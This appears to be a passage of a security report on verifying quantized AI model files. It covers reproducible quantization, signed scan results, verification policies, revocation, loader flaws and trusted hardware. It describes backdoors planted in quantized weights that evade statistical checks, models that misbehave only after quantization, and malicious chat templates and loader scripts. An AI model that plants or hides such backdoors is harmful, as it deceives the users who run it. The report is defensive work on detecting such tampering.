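Calibration data is harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one table from the same text and model, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the published version. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, yet using the new table changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized file. A publisher therefore has to supply the exact table and its digest, not just instructions for making it.

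A match in these trials meant that the tensors were identical. The researchers left the metadata out of the comparison because the quantization program writes local file paths into it. A scan result usually covers the whole file, so a rebuild with identical tensors could still fail to match the published file's scan result. Anyone rebuilding a file needs to compare the metadata separately, since it includes the chat template.

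### The compiler setting

Computers often need to calculate *a* × *b* + *c*. Some processors can do this in one fused step and round once, while others round after multiplying and again after adding, so the results can differ. Suppose a computer keeps only two significant digits and calculates 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2. In separate steps, it rounds 1.21 to 1.2 and gets 0, while in one fused step it gets 0.01.

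During quantization, the program tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it keeps, and therefore which bytes it stores. Rounding can differ between builds because compilers have different defaults for whether to fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. In Liu and Tsai's tests, the default arm64 build fused them and the x86 build didn't.

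The option `-ffp-contract=off` stops the compiler from fusing floating-point multiplications and additions. A llama.cpp contributor had already proposed it as a fix, and Liu and Tsai confirmed that it works. The two computers produced the same file for only one of four quantization types with default builds, but for all four when both builds used the option.

The change raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 10.744 to 10.750. This 0.06% increase is too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers tested one model and one quantization type, but a large loss elsewhere seems unlikely because the change only affects near-ties between scales. As of September 2026, llama.cpp's maintainers had not accepted the proposal.

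### Why signing the quantized file is not enough

Liu and Tsai argue that a signature from the volunteer who quantizes a model proves who made the file, but not that it came faithfully from the signed original. A dishonest volunteer could put a backdoor in the quantized weights and sign them, and the signature would be just as valid. The original publisher's signature doesn't help, because it covers a different file.

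Rebuilding a derived file from the scanned model can show that one came from the other, but only if honest rebuilds produce the same bytes. Otherwise, a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Liu and Tsai tested whether statistics could separate tampering from ordinary variation. When a verifier had to allow for all the environments they measured, about two million small random edits could go unnoticed in a model with 1.5 billion weights.

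A carefully aimed edit needed far fewer changes. In one test, it made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and all three statistical checks failed to detect it. This is strong evidence for requiring exact matches, which would expose even a single altered weight.

### The proposed manifest

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest that identifies every input: the digest of the original weights, the recipe, the exact calibration data, the other components and the environment. Independent rebuilders would repeat the quantization and publish signed reports of a match or mismatch in a transparency log. Ordinary users would check those reports instead of rebuilding the model.

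The tools for this mostly exist. In-toto can carry the manifest, and SLSA provenance has general fields that could hold the calibration data and build settings. But no specification that Liu and Tsai examined requires them. The IETF draft, for example, includes a digest of the quantization program but not the settings needed to build an equivalent program on another computer.

The proposal has several limits:

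- If the original weights are malicious, an honest rebuild will reproduce the problem and report a match.
- The manifest shows which calibration data the volunteer used, but that data could itself be chosen to do harm.
- The "original" in the manifest is often the volunteer's own full-precision conversion. Someone also has to rebuild that from the provider's files, which Liu and Tsai did for only one repository.
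- They tested only llama.cpp's quantization on ordinary processors. Methods that run on GPUs may not give repeatable results, and might need evidence from trusted hardware instead.
- At least one rebuilder has to be honest.

A match also doesn't show that a file works. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 quantized and full-precision builds from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven of them solved no more than 6 of 164 programming tasks, even though more precise versions of the same models worked. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and all five matched tensor for tensor, so the fault lay in the quantization recipe. For one model, adding calibration data raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks at three quantization levels.

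Patodiya's first comparison hashed the tensors in the order they appeared in the file, so every rebuild was reported as different. The rebuilds matched once the comparison ignored tensor order. Rebuilders who publish reports will have to agree on such details, or they will raise false alarms about legitimate files.

### Checking a random sample

Rebuilding a large model takes time, so a verifier might check only a few randomly chosen blocks. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) used this idea to test whether a storage company still had a customer's files. The same mathematics applies to checking a quantized model.

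Suppose a file has *N* blocks, an attacker has altered *m* of them, and a verifier checks *k* at random. The chance of finding at least one altered block is

P = 1 − (N − m choose k) / (N choose k)

where "*N* choose *k*" is the number of ways to pick *k* blocks from *N*. With 10 blocks, 2 of them altered, and 3 checks, the chance of missing both is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47%. The verifier therefore has a 53% chance of finding at least one.

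When the file has many more blocks than the verifier checks, a simpler formula is accurate enough:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

If an attacker has altered 1% of the blocks, 300 checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one altered block. A later version of the work, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* (2011), gives the example of 460 checks, which raises the chance above 99%. The total size of the file hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for 30 million blocks as for 30,000.

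Unfortunately, an attacker may need to alter far less than 1%. Liu and Tsai calculate that a model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. The number of checks needed then grows quickly as the attacker changes fewer of them:

| Altered blocks | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 270,000 (1%) | 95% | 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | About 810,000 |
| 1 | 0.001% | About 26 million |

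Sampling may not save much downloading either. To check a block, the verifier needs the matching original weights and must know they are genuine. If the publisher signed a single digest for the whole original file, the verifier must download all of it, about 14 gigabytes for this model. Liu and Tsai therefore prefer a full rebuild wherever possible.

Sampling is even less suitable for malware scans. A malicious chat template may occupy a few hundred bytes of a file several gigabytes long, so random checks would almost certainly miss it. A scanner has to read the template every time.

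### Which file should the scanner sign?

One original model can have more than 20 quantized versions, so an operator might prefer to scan the original once and let rebuilders confirm that the other versions came from it. This could work for a threat in the chat template if the rebuilders also compared the metadata, but it would save the operator almost no time because templates are quick to scan.

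The shortcut would save more work for backdoor searches, which involve running the model, but it is unsafe for them. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can look harmless at full precision and misbehave after quantization. A clean result for the original would then be correct and the rebuild would match exactly, but the user would still be running a harmful model.

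The operator should therefore scan and sign the exact file that users will load, which for most people with a laptop is the quantized one. If they will load adapters with it, the scan should cover those too. A separate result for the full-precision original is still useful to people who run, fine-tune or convert that file.

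## What must a user check before relying on a signed scan result?

A scan result can have a valid signature even if the signer is a stranger, the statement describes another file, or the scan is a year old. A verification policy sets rules for these cases in advance, so software can accept or reject a model without asking a person each time. Whoever will run the model should write the policy, because they know which scanners they trust and which threats would hurt them most.

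### The procedure

1. Copy all of the model's files to a folder that no other program can change, and compute the SHA-256 digest of each copy.
2. Find the signed scan result and verify its signature. If there is no result, reject the model.
3. Compare the signer's identity with a list of accepted signers, each paired with the scanner it may report on.
4. Compare the digests in the statement with those from step 1, and reject the model if any file has no match.
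5. Check the predicate type, the versions of the scanner and its rules, and the age of the scan.
6. Check that the result is "no threats found" and that the scope includes every check the policy requires.
7. Look for the digests in the operator's current list of withdrawn results.
8. Load the model from the folder in step 1, without downloading anything again.

Steps 2 to 4 follow in-toto's *Validation model*. The software checks each signature against the public keys on the user's list and rejects the envelope if none matches. It then decodes the statement and rejects it if no subject matches the file's digest. A statement that passes both checks goes to a policy engine, a program that applies the user's own rules, such as those in steps 5 to 7. Because the signature check comes first, the software never interprets a statement unless a key on the user's list signed it. The procedure covers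 one file and one attestation, and in-toto hasn't yet described how to handle several, so a user's policy has to specify what happens when two results disagree.

Existing tools can perform many of these checks. Sigstore's *In-Toto Attestations* explains that Cosign can verify an attestation and then test its contents against rules written in the policy languages CUE or Rego. GitHub's *gh attestation verify* describes a command that checks the signer's identity against the certificate and can pass its results to a policy engine. By default, however, the command verifies only provenance attestations. Unless the user specifies another predicate type, a success message gives no information about a malware scan.

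A company that checks models centrally and signs a summary for its employees' computers should record the policy it used. SLSA's *Verification summary* has fields for the time of the check and the policy's digest, so a computer can reject a summary made under rules that the company has since tightened.

### Two models under one policy

Suppose a company applies the policy below on 10 March 2026. The toy model has the clean result from the earlier example, dated 1 March. The second model contains only the word "world", and ExampleScan's operator scanned it on 8 March.

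| Check | The company's rule | Toy model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Signer | ExampleScan's operator, for ExampleScan only | Matches | Matches |
| Digest | Same as the local copy | 2cf24dba… matches | 486ea462… matches |
| Scanner | Version 4.2.0 | 4.2.0 | 4.2.0 |
| Rules | At most 7 days old when the scan began | 2 days | 2 days |
| Age of scan | At most 30 days | 9 days | 2 days |
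| Result | `no_threats_found` | Yes | Yes |
| Scope | Must include the chat template | Included | Excluded |
| Withdrawn results | File not listed | Not listed | Not reached |
| Decision | | Load | Reject |

The second model has a recent, genuine "no threats found" result from the right signer, but the operator excluded the chat template from the scan. The company can ask for a scan that includes the template or run one itself. It shouldn't accept the model just because most of the checks passed, since an attack can be carried out through the template alone.

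### Missing results

Someone who distributes a malicious model will delete any signed "threats found" result that accompanies it. A policy that rejects models only when it finds a bad result would therefore accept that model.

in-toto's *Attestation Spec* gives a general rule for avoiding this: deleting an attestation should never turn a refusal into an acceptance. Its example replaces "deny if a 'has vulnerabilities' attestation exists" with a requirement for a "no vulnerabilities" attestation. The same rule covers accidental loss, as when a user copies the weights and forgets the companion file.

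Few public models come with a signed scan result, so a company that adopted such a strict policy without preparation would reject nearly every model its staff wanted to use. The company can avoid this by scanning unsigned models itself, signing the results with its own key and adding that key to its list of accepted signers.

### Old results and withdrawn results

Even if the company requires a clean result, an attacker can reuse an old one. ExampleScan reported the toy model clean on 1 March but found a hidden instruction in its chat template on 21 March. On 25 March, the 1 March statement is 24 days old, which is still within the company's age limit, and its signature and digest are correct.

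Publishing the second result as another attestation may not help. According to GitHub's *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations* (2025), once a file has passed verification with GitHub's tool, adding another attestation can't change that outcome. This is reasonable for provenance, because otherwise anyone able to attach a bad attestation could block a good file. For scan results, though, the operator needs a separate way to withdraw a clean result.

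The simplest way to limit the risk from outdated results is to have them expire. If the company accepts only results from the past 30 days, it can rely on an outdated one for at most 30 days. A shorter limit reduces the risk but requires the operator to scan and sign every model more often.

A withdrawal list works faster. Each day the operator signs a dated list of the digests whose clean results it has withdrawn. At 32 bytes per digest, a list of 100,000 files is 3.2 megabytes. The user's software downloads the list, verifies it and rejects any file on it. If the list is missing or more than a couple of days old, the software has to reject every model, since an attacker could otherwise hide a withdrawal by blocking the download. Someone has to copy new lists onto any computer without internet access.

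A withdrawal list on its own would be nearly useless against a determined attacker, who can change one byte of a listed file to give it a new digest that isn't on the list. A policy that requires a clean scan result will still reject the changed file, because it has none.

Operators could also enter every "threats found" result in a public transparency log, where the model's owner can't delete it. That would warn people who use other scanners, but it would also publicize false alarms, which are common with some scanners. An operator who does this needs to give publishers a way to dispute a finding, and needs to correct the record when the publisher is right.

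A signed result is withdrawn only if someone finds the problem, so operators need to recheck old files when they add new rules. Fully rescanning a million models would take a lot of computation. But a rule about chat templates applies only to the templates, so an operator who keeps a copy of each one with the file's digest could test them all without rescanning the weights. A new method for finding learned backdoors would require rescanning the full models, and the operator would probably have to start with the most popular ones.

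### Copied statements, copied names and wrong signers

The digest check detects a clean scan statement copied from one model to another, but only if the software checks every file. If one matching file were enough to pass, an attacker could add a malicious script to a folder of properly scanned weights.

An attacker is more likely to succeed by signing a false statement with a real but unrelated identity. Anyone with an email account can get a Sigstore certificate, so an attacker could register an address that resembles ExampleScan's and sign "ExampleScan found no threats". The signature would be valid, and software would accept the statement if it looked for "examplescan" anywhere in the certificate or took the scanner's name from the statement. As with SLSA's pairs of signer and builder, the policy should list the operator's exact identity, the login service that verifies it, and the scanner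 whose results that operator may sign.

#### The fake Privacy Filter

The attack on people looking for OpenAI's Privacy Filter shows that a familiar name is weak evidence of where a model came from. OpenAI released the real model as `openai/privacy-filter` in April 2026, according to The Hacker News. On 7 May, HiddenLayer found malware in an imitation, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`.

The fake repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with 667 likes and a reported 244,000 downloads. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) says both numbers were almost certainly inflated. The names of 657 of the accounts that liked it followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Nobody knows how many real people ran the malware, but the case is good evidence against using popularity as a check.

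A policy that required OpenAI's signature would have rejected the repository, as long as the user had obtained OpenAI's signing identity from OpenAI. The copied description linked to a genuine OpenAI document, so a user who looked for the identity in that description could have seen real and false information together.

The fake repository's instructions had users start by running its own malicious script, which contained a function called `_verify_checksum_integrity`. Despite its name, the function turned off the security checks on its internet connection, then fetched and ran the attackers' command. Users therefore can't rely on a repository to verify itself. They need to get their verification software elsewhere and run it before anything in the download.

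A user also needs to check which files the scan result covers. The malware arrived through `loader.py`, so a clean result for the weights file would have been correct but would not have revealed it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with a nearly identical script. Most of the repositories' names suggested GGUF versions of popular models, so a user might well have expected to need only the GGUF file's scan result.

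#### SolarWinds

In the SolarWinds attack, the compromised software had the right name and signer, so it would have passed a check of its signature, signer and digest. Only examining its contents could have stopped it.

Pearcy uses this case to argue that models need scanning as well as signing. The argument is sound but limited. An attacker inside the publisher's build system can get the publisher's signature on a bad file, but can't get a clean result from a separate company unless that company's scanner misses the threat. The scanner might well have missed this backdoor. Without a detection pattern for it, the scanner could have reported "no threats found" for months, and the company would have had to withdraw those results once researchers discovered the attack.

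### Files that change after the check

Verifying a model does not protect the user if the software then loads something else. Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for running image, video and audio models, had several flaws of this kind. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) described them on 27 July, when people were installing the library about 200,000 times a day.

Some models need custom code from their repository. The Diffusers library is supposed to refuse to run this code unless the user sets `trust_remote_code`. Versions before 0.38.0 checked for custom code while downloading the model but loaded the code later. Any code that the check missed but the loading step found would therefore run without the user's permission.

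One flaw arose because the library downloaded and checked the settings file, then downloaded the rest of the repository in a second request. Each request fetched the newest version, so if the owner changed the repository in between, the user received code that nobody had checked. OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, likewise describes files that could change between validation and loading.

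The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests, so an attacker couldn't target a particular person. But they could briefly change a popular repository, change it back and repeat. If 10,000 people a day download a model for the first time, each change would catch an average of about 0.035 people, and a hundred changes would catch three or four.

Another flaw did not depend on timing. When the user didn't name a custom pipeline, the loading step turned Python's empty value, `None`, into a filename and looked for `None.py`, which the checking step did not look for. An attacker could put code in that file, and the model would still work normally.

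The remaining variants affected people who loaded a model from a folder on their own computer. In that case, Diffusers skipped the download step and the check inside it, so code in a subfolder, such as `unet/my_unet_model.py`, would run. A user who downloaded a model, verified its weights and loaded the local copy would thus have had less protection from the library than one who loaded it straight from the hub. The Hacker News reports that the library's maintainers advised people who couldn't update to look for unexpected Python files before loading a local copy. Step 4 of the procedure is more thorough because it rejects any file that the signed statement doesn't list.

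Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani found a similar flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models. After a user had approved a model's code, Transformers could download a newer version, show a warning, and run the new code anyway.

One recommendation is to pin a revision, which means asking for one exact version of a repository instead of the newest. This closes the timing gap but wouldn't have stopped `None.py`, which could be in the pinned version from the start. Users should pin the revision, hash all the files, make the folder read-only and block the loader's internet access. Better still, the loading software can compute the digest from the same bytes it reads into memory, so nobody can swap the files between the check and the load.

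### Stolen keys and key rotation

Someone who steals a scanner operator's private key can sign "no threats found" for any file, with any date. These false statements will pass every check except the one against the withdrawal list, and the thief can forge that list too if the operator signs it with the same key. The operator should sign the list with a separate key kept on another machine.

If a signing key is stolen, the operator has to revoke it. Users can keep the results it signed before the theft if a transparency log recorded when each signature was made. Without such a record, they should reject every result signed with that key, because the date in a statement is only the signer's claim.

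Operators should also replace keys on a schedule, so that an undetected theft does limited damage. Users add the new key to their policies before the operator starts signing with it. If results have a 30-day age limit, users can delete the old key 30 days after the operator last signs with it.

Replacing stolen credentials is harder, as the developers of Trivy found in 2026. Attackers took an access token from the project in late February. The team replaced its credentials around 1 March but, according to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, didn't revoke all the old ones at once. Replacing them took a few days, and in that time the attackers could have used a credential that still worked to steal the new ones. They attacked on 19 March and regained access by 22 March, after the team had tried to shut them out again. A scanner operator in the same position should cancel every old credential before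 creating any new ones, even if that interrupts the service.

### Who checks the scanner?

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how the March attack also turned the company's security scanner, Trivy, into malware. Many companies run Trivy automatically whenever they build software. The attackers published a malicious version, 0.69.4, and altered the add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub. The first half of the altered 204-line script stole passwords and keys, and the second half ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

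Trivy mainly finds known vulnerabilities, and the attack didn't involve scans of AI models. But a model scanner's operator could be attacked in the same way. The malware might copy any signing key it could reach, even if all the scan results were correct. An operator can reduce this risk by running the scanner on one machine and signing on another.

The attack also exposes a weakness in version checks. A policy that accepted "version 0.69.2 or later" would have accepted the malicious 0.69.4, although 0.69.2 and 0.69.3 were safe. The attackers also redirected 76 of the GitHub add-on's 77 version tags to their own code, so the tags did not reliably identify the code a user would get. A scan statement would be more useful if it recorded the scanner program's digest, and a policy should list the exact versions it accepts.

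#### Several scanners, or repeated scans

A user can require clean results from two operators, so that an attacker who steals one key or corrupts one scanner still lacks the second result. The operators should use different scanners, and different test conditions also help. For example, the fake Privacy Filter's script ran its downloaded command only on Windows and failed silently elsewhere, so a Linux sandbox could have logged the suspicious download but missed the malware.

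Requiring clean results from two scanners means more rejections, because either scanner can raise a false alarm. A reasonable compromise is to hold a model for human review when the scanners disagree.

If the scanner is open source and the model is public, anyone with a laptop can repeat the scan with the same program and rules, and could expose an operator who signed false results. This check works well for scanners that read a file by fixed rules, but less well for scanners like DITTO, whose results can vary between runs.

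#### Scans in trusted hardware

When outsiders can't repeat a scan because the scanner is commercial or the model is private, trusted hardware can supply evidence instead. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) built a system for proving claims about a model, such as its accuracy or how it was trained. Nobody appears to have used it for malware scans, but a scan likewise involves a program that reads a file and produces a short result.

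Laminator runs a measuring program in an enclave, a trusted execution environment that a program creates in its own memory. It works in four steps:

1. The processor's measurement of the enclave covers the measuring program and the libraries it uses, so changing any of them changes the enclave's identity.
2. The enclave hashes each input file while reading it into memory. Nobody can swap the file between the hash and the measurement.
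3. The program computes the result, and the processor's attestation system signs the result's digest together with the enclave's identity.
4. The user's software verifies this signature and looks up the identity in a list of approved enclaves. The list also specifies which claims each enclave may make, so a program approved for measuring accuracy can't certify training data.

Somebody still has to inspect the scanner and approve its enclave. In the prototype, Duddu and colleagues wrote the approvals directly into the verification software. A scanner's rules change often, and every update would need a new approval if the rules counted as part of the program. It would be easier to treat the rules as an input and report their digest along with the model's.

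Producing the hardware attestation usually took 15 to 32 milliseconds, regardless of model size. That is trivial compared with the time needed for training or a long test, but it increased the running time for a single answer from a small model by 40% to 3,955%, because the smallest model needed less than a millisecond to answer. Duddu and colleagues reduced this overhead by having the hardware certify a key once and then signing each answer with that key. Their table lists the remaining overhead as 0.17% to 1.17%, but the times listed beside those figures give 17% to 117%.

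For a scan, hashing the model file would take much longer than attestation. Laminator hashed a 59-megabyte model in about 97 milliseconds. At that rate, a 5-gigabyte file would take around eight seconds. An operator has to hash the file anyway, so attestation would add almost no time.

The largest model in these tests had only 14.7 million weights. Laminator's enclaves can't run large language models efficiently, which rules out most searches for learned backdoors. Its successor, described by Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, protects a whole virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. The group tested it on models with up to about 8 billion weights. Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, compares the extra running time of the two systems:

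| Task | Laminator | PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a dataset | 0.36% to 2.05% | 0.015% in memory, 68% from disk |
| Training | Up to 0.32% | 0.01% to 5.66% |
| Evaluation | Up to 0.35% | 0.12% to 10.11% |
| Fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.09% to 1.35% |
| Quantization | Not tested | 4.7% |

These figures cover only the measuring and signing, not any slowdown from running the work in protected hardware. The figure for datasets on disk is high because PAL\*M has to hash each record as the program reads it, in case somebody alters the disk in the meantime.

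A backdoor search, like an evaluation, runs the model on many inputs, so an overhead of up to about 10% is a fair guess. The quantization attestation ties the quantized model to the original and to the settings used, so a user could confirm where the file came from without rebuilding it.

Both systems rely on the hardware maker. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with a formal verification tool, but they assumed that the hardware works as described and excluded the same kinds of physical and timing attack that Atlas does. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that a leaked attestation key would undermine their system's guarantees, and cite earlier work that extracted keys from the kind of enclave they used. Trusted hardware makes it much harder for an operator to lie about a scan, but a user who needs strong assurance should still want a second scanner.

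### Signatures that a quantum computer could forge

RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519, the signature schemes in common use, all depend on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Someone with such a computer could work out an operator's private key from the public one, then sign false scan results and backdate them.

*AI Supply Chain Security* (Campbell, 2026) calls the threat "harvest-now, forge-later", by analogy with spies who store encrypted messages until they can read them. The analogy is imperfect because better encryption later can't protect a message already collected, whereas operators can remove the danger of forged signatures by replacing old keys and signatures in time. A forged signature works only on someone who still accepts the old key when the forgery appears.

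Scan results with a 30-day limit are therefore less exposed than other records. Publisher signatures and provenance records are at greater risk because people may want to check them for as long as a model remains in use. Campbell points out that models in defence, healthcare and transport can stay in service for years.

The US standards agency, NIST, has approved two suitable replacements. ML-DSA is the general choice. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, and Campbell recommends it as the conservative option for archives. During the changeover, a signer can sign the same statement with both an old and a new scheme, which is called a hybrid.

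A hybrid signature protects users only if their software requires both the old and new signatures. In-toto's basic procedure accepts an envelope as soon as one signature matches a recognized key. If the old key were still recognized, a forger could omit the new signature and get the envelope accepted with a forged old signature. The policy must either require both signatures on the operator's results or remove the old key.

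### Does a "clean" mark make people careless?

Critics can argue that a "clean" label does harm by itself, because people stop looking once they see it. SolarWinds fits this argument, as does the more recent Trivy attack. GitHub displayed "Immutable" next to the version tags that the Trivy attackers had redirected, and Aqua Security suspects that the attackers deliberately locked the tags after changing them. These two cases can't show how often labels mislead people or how many attacks labels prevent.

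Pearcy replies that scanning and signing cover each other's gaps. This is a good reason to use both, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because neither method catches a new threat that the scanner fails to recognize. The signature will preserve the scanner's mistake, and the user will have a dangerous file with both a clean scan result and a valid signature.

Software can make a signed result harder to misread by showing what the operator claimed, such as "ExampleScan completed four checks nine days ago and found no threats; it did not look for learned backdoors", instead of a green tick. Users can also limit the damage from a missed threat by running models without access to the internet or private files, and by monitoring what the models do. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, the security strategist Crystal Morin says the 2026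 intrusion at Hugging Face was discovered by monitoring for unusual behaviour inside the company's systems. A company that dropped such monitoring because its models had signed scan results would probably become less safe.
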